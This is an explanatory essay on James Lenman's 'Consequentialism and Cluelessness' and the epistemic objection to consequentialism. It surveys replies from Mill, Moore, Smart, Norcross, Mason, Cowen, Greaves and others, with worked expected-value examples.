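# James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" and the epistemic objection to consequentialism

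## The problem before 2000: effects that go on for ever

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. According to the epistemic objection, nobody can know most of those consequences, because an act's effects continue for as long as the world does, so a consequentialist has no way of finding out what to do. James Lenman gave the objection its best-known form in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

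Victorian critics of utilitarianism had already raised this worry. G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, two leading consequentialists of the twentieth century, answered that distant effects probably fade away. That answer looked weak by the end of the century.

### Actual and expected consequences

The most familiar consequentialists are utilitarians, who measure how good consequences are by the happiness or well-being they contain. Other consequentialists also count things like knowledge or beauty. The objection applies to all of them, because they all count every effect, whenever it happens.

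Consequentialists disagree about whether the rightness of an act depends on its actual or its likely effects. According to objective consequentialism, the right act is the one whose actual consequences, over all time, are best. According to subjective consequentialism, it is the one with the highest expected value, given what the agent has reason to believe. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

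Suppose a coastguard has one boat and two calls for help. Two people are waiting on a sandbank, and the boat will certainly reach them in time. In the other direction lies a wreck. There is a 30 per cent chance that ten sailors are alive on it and a 70 per cent chance that nobody is. If only lives saved count, going to the sandbank has a value of 2, and going to the wreck has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. So a subjective consequentialist sends the boat to the wreck. Now suppose the wreck turns out to be empty. On the objective version the coastguard did the wrong thing, although no one could have known it. (The coastguard did know that the wreck would probably turn out to be the worse choice. Maximizing expected value is not the same as picking the act most likely to turn out best.)

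In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, Smart proposed separate words for the two kinds of assessment. An act is "right" if it in fact produces the best results and "rational" if it is likely to, on the evidence available. Smart's example is a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 who jumps into a river to save someone from drowning and finds that he has rescued Hitler. In Smart's terms, the rescue was rational and the motive was good, but the act was wrong.

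The objective version has the odd implication that you can be required to do something you don't know how to do. Elinor Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, repeats an example from Frances Howard-Snyder in which the only way to save someone's life is to beat the grandmaster Karpov at chess. You can physically make the winning moves, but you don't know which ones they are. Many consequentialists have responded to such cases by tying rightness to what the agent could reasonably expect. Mason calls that position prospectivism, and it is close to what this account calls subjective consequentialism.

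That move creates a problem, because expected values can't be calculated without probabilities. Smart doubted that anyone could put a number on the chance of a new war, and thought utilitarianism would lack a secure foundation until someone produced an adequate theory of objective probability. He added that ordinary prudence has the same problem.

### Kagan's statement and Mill's reply to Whewell

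Shelly Kagan set out the worry in *Normative Ethics* (1998), calling it perhaps the most common objection to consequentialism. Tyler Cowen quotes the passage at length in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) and notes that Kagan is summarizing the objection, not endorsing it. According to the objection, no one can know the future, so no one can be certain of all the consequences of an act. An act that all the evidence favoured may still have horrible results, which would make it wrong. Waiting doesn't help, since any event can go on having unseen effects throughout history. So we can never say for sure that an act was right, and a theory that implies this hardly looks like a correct theory of morality.

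The first complaint here is that consequentialism gives no guidance, and the second is that its verdicts never become final, since a historian writing a thousand years after the act would still be waiting for the rest of its effects. Subjective consequentialism answers the second complaint, because what the agent had reason to believe at the time does not change afterwards. It answers the first only if an agent can work out which act has the higher expected value while knowing almost nothing about most of the effects.

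The phrase "for sure" also makes the objection look weaker than it is. Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that we can be certain of very little, so it is no special problem for a moral theory that we can't be certain which of two acts has the better consequences. The troubling claim is that we can never have even the faintest idea which does. To get from uncertainty to that claim, a critic has to show that the effects we fail to foresee are big enough to swamp the ones we do foresee.

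The Cambridge philosopher William Whewell had already argued something close to the stronger claim. He granted that right acts promote human happiness, all their consequences considered, but denied that anyone could build a morality on this, because "we cannot calculate all the consequences of any action". His example was a flattering lie, which gives obvious pleasure but does tiny, hard-to-trace harm to general trust. It is hard to see how anyone could show by calculation that the harm is greater.

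John Stuart Mill answered in an essay of 1852, now in *Essays on Ethics, Religion and Society*. He called Whewell's point an irrelevant truism, since being unable to foresee everything doesn't mean we can foresee nothing. If uncertainty about consequences ruled out a morality of consequences, Mill argued, it would also rule out prudence, yet people regularly manage their own affairs by forecasting. He added that moral rules require us to predict only the effects of classes of actions, which is "a much easier matter" than predicting the effects of a single act. Anyone can see what would happen if people were free to kill whenever they thought it would make the world better, even though no one can trace what one particular murder will lead to. Mill also argued that if a hundred violations would destroy a useful rule, each violation is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, even when we can't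 trace it.

This reply works well against Whewell's example of the flattering lie, but less well against Kagan's version. Prudence requires forecasts over one lifetime at most, while a consequentialist has to count everything that ever happens. The effects Mill had in mind, such as the loss of trust and of personal safety, show up within a few years, and we know about them from experience. Nobody has comparable experience of the effects of murder after two thousand years, either for single murders or for murder as a class.

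### Moore and Smart on fading

Moore took the far future much more seriously. In 1903 he held that our duty is the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. To know that an act is our duty, we would therefore need to know all its effects throughout an infinite future, along with the effects of every alternative. Moore concluded that, since we never know this, we never have any reason to suppose that an act is our duty.

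Moore then tried the humbler task of saying which of a few likely alternatives will probably turn out better. Our forecasts reach a few centuries at most, so even this requires us to assume that later events will not generally reverse the balance of good we can foresee.

Moore suggested defending the assumption on the ground that an act's effects diminish over time. Later events depend more and more on other circumstances, which are the same whichever act we choose. An act at first makes large changes in a small area, and later seems to make only trifling changes over a wide one. Since most things of great value or disvalue are of the large, local kind, the later effects of two alternative acts may differ so little in value that they can't outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate effects.

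Moore cautiously suggested that the assumption may "perhaps" be justified in some such way, and that someone might be able to show this by studying how the effects of events become neutral over time. Without such a proof, he said, we have no rational ground for calling one act even probably right and another wrong. Greaves correctly reads Moore as mostly insisting that consequentialists need a defence, with fading as a candidate.

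Smart made the bolder claim that distant consequences rapidly approach zero, "like the furthermost ripples on a pond after a stone has been dropped into ...". He also denied that the consequences go on to infinity, because all sentient life on earth will eventually die out.

Smart saw an exception. If Adam and Eve decide whether to have a child, the choice is between the end of the human race and an endless line of descendants, and that effect does not shrink. They can still decide without knowing the details if they have some reason to expect each generation to be more happy than unhappy. For an ordinary couple, by contrast, Smart assumed that ecological forces will settle the size of the future population, so that if this couple has no remote descendants, other people will have more. And there is no reason to suppose that one family's descendants will be happier than another's.

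That last remark appeals to our ignorance of effects rather than to their fading, and Smart doesn't separate the two arguments. He thought that, outside all-or-nothing cases, utilitarians need some sort of ripples postulate to make their theory workable. He found such a postulate plausible enough but admitted, "I do not know how to prove such a postulate." He also warned that non-consequentialists who recognize a duty of beneficence, such as W. D. Ross, would face the same problem without it.

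A few pages later, Smart discusses the nursery rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the loss of the shoe, the horse, the rider, the battle and finally the kingdom. Smart wanted to show that blaming the blacksmith would do no good, which seems right. But the example is a bit awkward here, because the effect it describes gets bigger at every step.

A consequentialist could also stipulate that effects count for less the later they come. Economists discount money in a similar way. Cowen notes that at high enough discount rates most consequences stop mattering within about thirty years. But at five per cent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, and it is hard to see why a person's death should matter so much less because of its date.

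### From a delay in the street to a different population

The idea that effects fade was undermined most by a fact about reproduction that Derek Parfit brought to philosophers' attention in 1984. Each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm out of millions. If your parents had conceived a child even a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilized the egg. If they had waited a month, the egg would have been different too, and on any plausible account of personal identity you would never have existed.

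An identity-affecting action is an act that changes which people will later exist. Some acts do this in an obvious way, such as killing a would-be parent or introducing two friends who later marry. Parfit's point implies that a great many other acts do it too. Greaves follows one of them through:

1. On the way home from work, you stop to help an old lady across the road.
2. For the rest of the day, both of you reach every point on your journeys at a slightly different time.
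3. You get in the way of some people and out of the way of others, and so speed up or delay them by a few seconds. They do the same to the people they meet.
4. Some of these people were going to conceive a child that day. They may still conceive one, but at a slightly different moment, and so a different child.
5. That child grows up and does a lifetime of things that the other child would not have done, and each of those things has effects of its own.

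The difference between everything one person does in a lifetime and everything another person would have done instead is nearly always larger than the benefit of helping the old lady once. So after one generation the unforeseen effects of helping her exceed the foreseen ones, and there is no sign of them shrinking.

In fact it grows. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2020), Derek Shiller reconstructs the reasoning, which is that a change of a few individuals in one generation leads, on average, to at least twice as many changes in the next. In a population of constant size, people have two children each on average, so one new person has two children who would not otherwise have existed, then four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. After ten generations that makes 1,024 people, and after twenty about a million. After thirty-three, or some 825 years, the figure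 would pass 8.5 billion, more than the number of people now alive. Real family lines cross, so the doubling must slow down well before then. But this counts only descendants, and the new people also affect who else is born, for example by holding up traffic or marrying people who would have married someone else.

One reply is that it doesn't matter who exists. Smart's ecological forces could keep the number of people the same, and if different people lead broadly similar lives, the total value could stay about the same. Tolstoy held a version of this view about history, on which even Napoleon made no real difference. Cowen finds it implausible, because the twentieth century would probably have gone very differently without Hitler, Lenin and Mao. The argument only needs a few people to change history. Cowen suggests that if Hitler's great-great-grandfather had bent down to pick one more daisy,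 Europe today would be very different. Lenman's own story, about a bandit who spares one of Hitler's distant ancestors, relies on the same mechanism.

This also shows where Moore went wrong. Each later event does depend on a huge number of circumstances besides our act, as he said, but those circumstances vary with our act, because they include other people and our act changes who those people are. An event with many causes can also still be sensitive to each of them. As Shiller notes, a person's existence depends on countless earlier acts, and the person would not have existed if almost any of them had gone differently. Shiller thinks Moore may have missed this because he wrote when little was known about genetics. Shiller has since revived the idea that effects fade, on the new ground that the world may be governed partly by chance. Others have hoped that good and bad effects cancel out.

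### Doing without the ripples

In *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, Alastair Norcross (1990), a consequentialist, saw no good reason to believe Smart's postulate that an act's effects fade over time, and thought consequentialism could do without it. He imagines a dictator who lets you choose whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. If a coin toss you never see comes up heads, another prisoner, Jones, shares Smith's fate, and if it comes up tails, Jones gets the opposite. Choosing life for Smith saves one and a half people in expectation, and choosing death saves half a person, so you should obviously choose life.

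With a third prisoner, Wilson, who has a separate coin, choosing life saves two people on average and choosing death saves one. This time choosing life can turn out worse, because if both coins land tails, it saves only Smith, and choosing death would have saved the other two. That one-in-four chance gives you no reason to let Smith die.

Norcross then raises the number of other prisoners to seven million and claims that the choice is just as clear. If each of them has a separate coin, the chance that choosing life for Smith saves more people overall is only about 50.015 per cent, so you have almost no idea which choice will turn out better. But choosing life for Smith still raises the expected number of survivors by exactly one.

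This is a strong answer for cases that involve actual coin tosses. Norcross conceded that the example does not exactly model our ignorance of the future, but thought a more complicated one would make the same point. In the palace, however, you may give each prisoner an even chance because you know that the tosses are fair. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the people who will be alive in the year 3000 because someone stopped to help an old lady across the road. If the effects of what those people do will not fade into insignificance, a consequentialist needs some other reason to treat them like the toss of a coin.

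## Lenman's argument of 2000

Lenman's best-known example takes place around 100 BC in what is now southern Germany. A bandit called Richard has raided a village and killed everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he finds hiding in a house that is about to burn. He lets her live out of pity. But suppose Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Then Hitler's millions of victims are also victims of Richard's decision to spare her, and perhaps, by consequentialist standards, he should have killed her too.

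The family connection is less of a fluke than it sounds. Shiller points out that Hitler's family tree, traced back to Angie's generation, has on the order of 2<sup>100</sup> places in it. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places each. Most people of that time who have any twentieth-century descendants at all can count Hitler among them. (The villagers Richard killed could well have become ancestors of later tyrants too, so for all anyone knows, their murders prevented atrocities.)

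Angie was also the ancestor of a huge number of other people, and a twentieth century without any of them might have gone better or worse than ours. Nobody can add all this up even in hindsight, and Richard couldn't have done so in advance, so the example doesn't show that he should have killed her.

### From Richard's choice to Hitler's

The steps below follow MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout from a 2009 ethics course:

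1. Acts that change which people will exist usually have massive effects that no one can trace. So do acts that lead to such acts.
2. Many of the most morally important acts, such as killings, are of this kind, and so are a very large number of trivial ones.
3. So the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the effects these acts actually have.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
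5. So if consequentialism is true, it is nearly impossible to tell whether most of our important acts are right.
6. By starting the Holocaust, Hitler changed on an enormous scale which people would later exist.
7. So if consequentialism is true, it is nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
8. It is not even nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
9. So consequentialism is false.

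Hardly anyone would deny step 8. A follower of Tolstoy might deny step 1 by claiming that the Holocaust would have happened without Hitler, but as Cowen argued, it is hard to believe that individuals matter so little. A consequentialist could also count fewer things as consequences. We often treat a causal chain as ending where someone else makes a free choice, and in that sense Hitler's crimes are not consequences of anything Richard did. But as the handout notes, this seems foreign to the spirit of consequentialism. Our reasons for giving to famine relief don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine.

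That leaves step 4, which is true only of objective consequentialism. A subjective consequentialist can say that Hitler had every reason to expect the murder of millions and no reason to expect any benefit that would make up for it, so the Holocaust was wrong whatever happens in the year 3000. Similarly, Richard had no more reason to think that sparing Angie would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would. These two possibilities offset each other, which leaves the value of Angie's life as a reason to spare her. If this works, an act's expected value depends only on its foreseeable effects.

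Lenman considered this move and gave four reasons for rejecting it. (Lenman did keep the problem simple in one respect, by supposing that each act leads to one determinate future. Futures that branch by chance, Lenman thought, would make things even harder for consequentialists.)

### Indifference and the unknown book

Lenman's most serious complaint is that the move relies on the principle of indifference, which says that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to expect one than another. This sounds reasonable. If you know nothing about whether a coin is fair, it would be odd to give heads any probability other than one half.

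But the principle's answer can depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. You know its cover is a single colour, but not which one. Either the book is red or it isn't, and you have no evidence either way, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. But if you list ten possible colours, with no evidence favouring any of them, red gets 1/10. The principle contradicts itself even if you stick to yes-or-no questions, because red, blue and green would each get 1/2, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 1.

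Even if you list the colours, the probability of red depends on whether you count turquoise as a colour of its own or as a kind of blue.

Greaves adds that continuous quantities cause the most trouble, since there are often several equally natural ways to measure them. Suppose you know only that a square field has sides of less than 2 kilometres. If you spread your probability evenly over the possible lengths, there is a 1/2 chance that the sides are shorter than 1 kilometre. If you spread it evenly over the possible areas, which run from 0 to 4 square kilometres, the chance is 1/4, because the sides are shorter than 1 kilometre exactly when the area is less than 1 square kilometre.

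Many philosophers of probability have concluded from puzzles like these that we should give up the principle altogether, so Lenman is in good company.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that consequentialists don't need the principle. Saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and anyone who thinks this estimate should change must give a reason. The possibility that the child will be an ancestor of a future Hitler is such a reason only if a future Hitler is more likely if the child lives than if the child dies.

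This seems right about who has the burden of proof, but it doesn't remove the need for a principle of indifference. Someone who leaves the unforeseeable outcomes out of an expected value has in effect given them a total value of zero. Greaves imagines an agent who is 90 per cent confident, for no reason, that some distant disaster would result from one act rather than the other. We need something like a principle of indifference to explain what is wrong with that agent.

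Still, the consequentialist needs much less than the full principle. The probability of a tyrant in the twenty-second century doesn't matter, so long as helping an old lady across the road doesn't change it. The book puzzle requires finding a probability from scratch, whereas here we only have to compare two. Greaves therefore defends a restricted principle for such cases. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that we can't reason about practical matters without the principle, even though we can't defend it independently.

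### The dog on the beach

Lenman argues that even if the consequentialist may use the principle, the foreseeable benefits would give us only very weak reasons, because they are tiny compared with everything else at stake.

Lenman imagines a planner of the D-Day landings who has to choose between two French beaches. One is probably much better than the other, and the future of civilization may depend on the choice, but the planner has no military reason to prefer either. The planner does know that a dog will break its leg if the troops land at the first beach. Lenman thinks this is at best an extremely weak reason to choose the second. For a consequentialist, the reason to do any ordinary good deed is similarly weak, because even the value of saving a life is tiny compared with that of its unforeseeable effects.

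Chappell answers that the strength of a reason depends on the absolute size of the benefit, not on its size relative to everything else. The MIT handout contains the same reply, that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. The dog gives you a weak reason because a broken leg is a small harm compared with most things generals consider, and it would be just as small in peacetime. If the example involves people instead of a dog, as in a later version by Cowen, the reason no longer looks weak.

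Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an act brings a foreseeable benefit of 1 and has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each as big as the benefit and each independently as likely to be good as bad. These effects total 0 on average, but they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. As Greaves explains, the typical size of such a total grows with the square root of the number of effects. Here the total's standard deviation, which measures how far it usually falls from its average, is √10,000 = 100.

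So the act's overall advantage over doing nothing has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 100, and its distribution is close to a bell curve. There is about a 50.4 per cent probability that the act turns out better, because it does so unless the unforeseeable effects fall more than 1 (a hundredth of a standard deviation) below their average. But the expected advantage is 1 + 0 = 1, the same as it would have been with no unforeseeable effects.

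The chance that acting on a reason turns out for the best is a bad measure of the reason's strength. The coastguard, for example, should head for the wreck even though that will probably turn out to be the worse choice. Lenman's conclusion would follow if this measure were correct.

A similar problem arises in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists hold that God may have reasons beyond our understanding for allowing terrible evils. Critics object that we too may then have reasons beyond our understanding not to prevent evils, so we would never know whether to intervene. According to *Sceptical Theism, the Butterfly Effect and Bracketing the Unknown* (2017), this objection confuses probabilities with expected utilities.

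Lenman also worried that some acts might have no large unforeseeable effects. If such effects weaken our reasons, our reasons for those acts would keep their full strength. You might then have a stronger reason to soothe a dying hermit's headache, which will never affect anyone else, than to save a child whose life will affect millions. That would be absurd, but it follows only if unforeseeable effects weaken reasons, and the example gives no ground for thinking they do. If they don't, the reason to save the child is much stronger.

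### Knowing that nothing will happen and not knowing what will

Lenman also objects that an effect can have an expected value of zero in two very different ways. You may know that an act makes no significant difference, or you may know that it makes a massive difference but have no idea whether for better or worse. He calls it "a sophistry" to treat these as equivalent.

Suppose one button does nothing, and another has an even chance of saving a million people or killing a million. Pressing either has an expected value of zero, but most people would not feel the same about them. Chappell agrees that the buttons differ, but thinks the difference should show up in our attitudes instead of our decisions. On this view, we should feel far more anguish about the second button and very much want to find out what it does.

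Expected value can account for that wish. If someone offered to tell you what the second button does, half the time you would learn that it saves a million people and press it, and the other half you would leave it alone. The offer is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 lives in expectation, whereas the same offer about the first button is worth nothing. Both buttons have an expected value of zero, but you should make the same decision about them only if you can't find out anything more.

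This answers most of the complaint, but the example relies on an even chance. Lenman's point was about total ignorance, and someone who has no idea what the second button does may doubt that the chance is one half, or that it has any particular value. Without a probability, the expected value would be undefined rather than zero. So I think this objection has force only if the objection to indifference does.

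### Why care about expected value?

Lenman also asked, more generally, why consequentialists should maximize expected value when they care about how things actually turn out. He argued that the only possible justification is that doing so will in fact produce the best results. But to know that, we would have to know the actual long-run results of following this policy, and his argument is that we don't know long-run results.

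One answer is that the policy is likely to do more good than harm over many choices. If someone repeats the act in the illustration 10,000 times, with new and independent unforeseeable effects each time, the foreseeable benefits add up to 10,000. The standard deviation of the total unforeseeable effects is 100 × √10,000, also 10,000. The chance that the acts have done more good than harm is then about 84 per cent, and after 40,000 acts it is almost 98 per cent. Someone who does one such act a day would need about 27 years to reach 84 per cent, and this gives little reassurance about any single act. The calculation also depends on the assumption that the unforeseeable effects average zero, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

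Chappell doesn't think the justification has to be about getting the best result. Following Frank Jackson, he points out that it can be rational to choose an option you know is not the best. A doctor may have a safe drug that relieves an illness and two others, one that would cure the patient completely and one that would kill the patient. If the doctor can't tell those two apart, the safe drug is clearly the right choice, even though one of the others would certainly have done better. The MIT handout suggests that consequentialists might adopt the subjective version for independent reasons, as an account of what makes acts right and not only as a method for finding the best ones. This seems to be their best response, because someone who says that rightness depends on what the agent had reason to expect doesn't first need to prove that acting rightly will make history go better.

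### An ethics of character

Lenman sympathizes with theories that focus on people's characters and wills and are "broadly Kantian or Aristotelian in spirit", a phrase Cowen quotes. For a Kantian, what matters most is the principle someone acts on, and for an Aristotelian it is whether the act expresses virtues like courage and kindness. Neither has to forecast the next two thousand years to judge an act. On these views, Richard was a murderer who once showed mercy, and Hitler was evil because of what he set out to do.

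On this view, agents should ordinarily not treat the unforeseeable consequences of their acts, which Lenman calls "invisible," as a moral concern. Lenman grants that these consequences matter, but in the way that earthquakes and meteor strikes do, and we can't sensibly bring up Hitler's crimes when we discuss the moral failings of the person who spared Hitler's ancestor.

Chappell finds this very implausible. Suppose the gods give you a magic box and tell you only that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. You have no idea which, so the holocaust gives you no reason either to open the box or to leave it shut. But surely you should care enormously which it is, and wish someone would tell you. A person who shrugged and said it didn't matter morally would show callous disregard for future people.

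Lenman could reply that the box is no ordinary case, because the gods have told you about the holocaust. But by Lenman's own argument, we know that our ordinary acts also have massive effects, even if we can't name them. On a more modest reading, Lenman claims only that unforeseen results shouldn't change our opinion of the person who acted. That is very plausible, but consequentialists can agree with it. Smart said much the same about the man who rescued Hitler from drowning.

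### Do other theories have the same problem?

Most people who reject consequentialism still think that consequences matter to some extent. They think, for example, that we have a duty to help others, alongside duties to keep promises and respect rights. If we can't have any idea whether an act does more good than harm, they can't know when they are fulfilling the duty to help. Greaves makes this point and notes that Smart, Kagan and Mason made it earlier, although many others, including Lenman, write as if the problem were peculiar to consequentialism.

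Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that objective consequentialism has a worse problem than cluelessness, and that this problem also affects several other theories. If you help an old lady instead of going to the pub, Hájek thinks there is no fact about which children people would have conceived if you had gone. So there is also no fact about how good the consequences would have been, which means our problem isn't ignorance of such a fact.

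MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, go further than Greaves and claim that non-consequentialists are worse off. They describe a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. A roll below the average saves someone's life, and any other roll kills someone. Most non-consequentialists would say that you must not shake the box, because the chance of saving a person doesn't make up for the chance of killing one.

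But driving to the supermarket is much like shaking the box. It changes who will be born, and over the centuries those people will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. On the usual non-consequentialist view, reasons against doing harm are stronger than both reasons to benefit people and reasons against merely allowing harm. If harms count double, the 10,000 unforeseeable effects no longer cancel out. On average, 5,000 are good and 5,000 are bad, so they add up to 5,000 − 10,000 = −5,000, which a foreseeable benefit of 1 can't outweigh. If you sit still at home, you merely allow whatever happens. So it seems you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life, a conclusion MacAskill and Mogensen consider absurd.

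The obvious reply, which Lenman gives, is that these remote effects are not morally important, because they are complicated and inscrutable and come about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen consider several versions of this reply and conclude that they all fail, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper.

Someone who shares Lenman's doubts about indifference can also resist the argument by rejecting its assumption that unforeseeable harms are no more likely if you stay at home than if you go out. But if unforeseeable effects count and we can't assign them probabilities, then non-consequentialists are as clueless about a trip to the supermarket as Lenman says consequentialists are. MacAskill and Mogensen themselves suggest that non-consequentialists should accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future, which many consequentialists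 already accept.

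## Replies from 2004 to 2015: large benefits, slight clues and patterns of action

Lenman's case against expected value depends mostly on the claim that we have no right to treat unforeseeable effects as balanced. Mason replied in 2004 that nobody can reason about what to do without treating them that way. Someone choosing between two bakeries might meet the love of their life in the queue at either one, which would matter far more than the bread, but they still go to the one with the better bread. If all practical decisions involve something like this, giving up the principle of indifference would mean giving up practical rationality altogether, not just consequentialism.

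Mason compares the principle of indifference to induction, which means drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. Nobody has justified induction without relying on it. The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought it needed no outside justification, because reasoning inductively is part of what being rational means, and Mason suggests that we understand indifference in the same way. This is a good reply to critics who reject consequentialism but still rely on indifference in everyday choices, such as which bakery to go to. It is less reassuring to someone who doubts that reasoning that works for such choices also applies to effects over the next two thousand years.

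### A bomb in Manhattan

Two years later, Cowen looked for cases in which consequences obviously should guide us, however little we know about the far future. In his example, a suicide bomber is about to set off a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan, and stopping the bomber would save millions of people. Nobody would be relieved to hear that Manhattan had been destroyed, even though saving it would change who is born later and so might lead to another Hitler, and even though the explosion could conceivably turn out for the best, for example by leading to disarmament.

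Cowen adds that the longer-run estimates also favour stopping the bomber. The explosion could embolden other terrorists, cause panic and perhaps start a general collapse, and we have no reason to expect a new benefit large enough to offset these harms. This is persuasive, but effects we have some reason to expect are foreseeable, so Lenman could accept the whole argument and still ask about the unforeseeable effects.

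Cowen's answer about the rest is that the long run may never come. An asteroid might destroy the earth soon after the bomber's attempt, and then only the immediate deaths would matter. Cowen needs only some chance of this, not the assumption that it will happen, which would be cheating. Nobody who thinks the future is radically uncertain can rule that chance out. Cowen concludes that if everything else is incalculable, this scenario should decide the matter.

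It's an ingenious argument, but the asteroid doesn't seem to do any work. Let S be the value of the lives saved now, L the expected difference that stopping the bomber makes to later history if there is one, and p the probability of an early end. Then the expected advantage of stopping the bomber is

p × S + (1 − p) × (S + L) = S + (1 − p) × L.

If L is zero, this equals S with or without an asteroid. If L has no definite value, the total has none either, unless the world is certain to end. Cowen therefore needs a further rule for setting aside the scenarios we can't evaluate and deciding by the others. There may be a good rule of that kind, but Lenman would want a defence of it, as with indifference. The rule would also make very small benefits decisive, since a dog's broken leg also matters if an asteroid is coming.

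Cowen also invites anyone who is unmoved by the Manhattan example to imagine a larger loss. The attack could destroy the United States or the entire world, or a cosmic disaster could kill 99.9999 per cent of all intelligent life in the universe. At some point it becomes silly to reply that things might work out better in the end. That seems right, but the last example doesn't really set a present loss against an unknown future, because the disaster destroys most of the future as well.

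(Cowen distinguishes all this from a puzzle about infinity. If the universe contains infinite value, no finite benefit may make any difference to the total. But that would be a problem even for someone who could foresee everything.)

### Why the dog seems not to matter

Cowen also tries to explain why a dog's broken leg seems such a poor reason for choosing between two D-Day beaches. He suspects that our intuition relies on what he calls the Principle of Roughness. When two options differ in complex ways, we may reasonably judge them to be roughly equal in value. If one becomes slightly better, we may still judge them roughly equal.

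Suppose you think Mozart and Beethoven were about equally great, and then someone discovers a lovely two-minute piano piece by Beethoven. You don't have to conclude that Beethoven was the greater composer. You would if you had judged them exactly equal before, but your comparison wasn't that precise.

The standard reply to Lenman requires the unforeseeable effects of two acts to offset each other exactly in expectation, so that a small foreseeable benefit can decide between the acts. If those effects are only roughly equal, the acts may still be roughly equal even when one of them also helps an old lady across the road. This is a more serious threat to consequentialism than the complaint that small benefits give us weak reasons.

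Cowen notes that many people find the principle intuitive, but he doesn't defend it. He argues that even if they are right, it makes only small benefits less important. Fifty new symphonies as good as Beethoven's Fifth or Ninth would probably settle the question. Similarly, a large enough benefit will stand out from what Cowen calls the "sea of long-run outcome variance".

But Beethoven completed only nine symphonies, so fifty more would be a huge addition even compared with everything the two composers wrote. If the analogy holds, a benefit would have to be huge compared with the whole unknown future to settle the comparison, and even saving Manhattan might not be large enough.

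But Cowen's next example suggests that Roughness doesn't explain the intuition. This time, landing at one beach will kill a hundred innocent civilians, whose deaths won't affect the war, and landing at the other will kill none. The planner still has no idea which beach is better for defeating Hitler, but should obviously spare the civilians. Yet a hundred lives are also tiny compared with the future of civilization, so if Roughness made the dog irrelevant, it should probably make the civilians irrelevant too. That leaves the simpler explanation given earlier, that a dog's broken leg is a small harm.

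### A small chance of a windstorm

In all these versions, the planner knows nothing about which beach is better for the invasion. Cowen thinks this is very unusual. Suppose the planner learns that one beach would be better in a windstorm. Windstorms are very rare in France at that time of year, and in any other weather the planner has no idea which beach is better. The planner should still choose the one that is better in a windstorm.

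Even a remote possibility can matter a great deal when the stakes are this high. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a windstorm is 1 in 1,000, and that choosing the right beach would save a million more lives if one occurred. Then choosing that beach saves 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 lives in expectation, ten times the number of civilians in the previous example.

Cowen considers two ways of describing what we don't know. On a Bayesian view, we can always attach a probability to an outcome, if only by asking at what odds we would bet on it. The probabilities would then rarely be exactly equal, so we would usually have some reason to favour one beach. On the other view, named after the economist Frank Knight, some events are so unlike anything else that we can't give them probabilities. But Cowen points out that even this ignorance comes in degrees. You may have "no idea" what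 you are getting for your birthday and "no idea" about intelligent life on other planets, but you know a lot more about the first. So he thinks we will often have at least a slight idea which option is better, even if we can't put a number on it.

More uncertainty doesn't by itself make consequences less important either. In another of Cowen's examples, a bioterror attack has given a million children smallpox, and there are two experimental remedies. Each might cure anywhere from 300,000 to 600,000 children, and one is slightly more likely to cure more. We should use that one, and we should still use it if the range widens to anything from zero to a million. The added uncertainty doesn't give the doctors a reason to aim at something other than curing children.

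The smallpox example is convincing about variance, or how widely the possible results are spread. But the doctors have a slight idea which remedy is better. Lenman can agree that they should act on it and still deny that we have even a slight idea whether helping an old lady will make the thirtieth century better or worse.

Slight clues can also favor acts that common sense rejects. Suppose the beach with the hundred civilians is the better one in a windstorm. With the figures above, landing there saves 1,000 − 100 = 900 lives in expectation, so the planner should apparently let the civilians die because of a 1-in-1,000 chance of bad weather. Cowen shows that a little information about major consequences can guide consequentialists, though perhaps not in the way they expected. If we have slight clues about the far future, they could easily outweigh the foreseeable benefits of most of what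 we do.

### Big events

Cowen concludes that we should pursue good consequences, with special attention to very important ones, a view he calls "big event consequentialism". His examples of important consequences include preventing the use of nuclear weapons, reducing global poverty and maintaining liberal democracy. Saving a dog from a broken leg and making American families $20 richer are small events. Small events still count for something, but he thinks our ignorance of the future may well reduce their importance.

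An obvious objection is that small benefits add up. Lifting one person out of poverty a billion times is as valuable as lifting a billion people out of poverty at once. Cowen replies that we sometimes face a single choice, and then it doesn't matter what many similar choices would add up to. He adds that some values may be lexical, meaning that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh them. For example, perhaps no number of dogs' broken legs is as bad as the loss of a civilization.

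The first answer seems weak, because almost any choice looks isolated if you consider it by itself. If a billion people each reasoned this way, they could neglect a billion small benefits. The second answer may be right about dogs and civilizations, but it doesn't help with poverty, where the large benefit consists of many copies of the small one.

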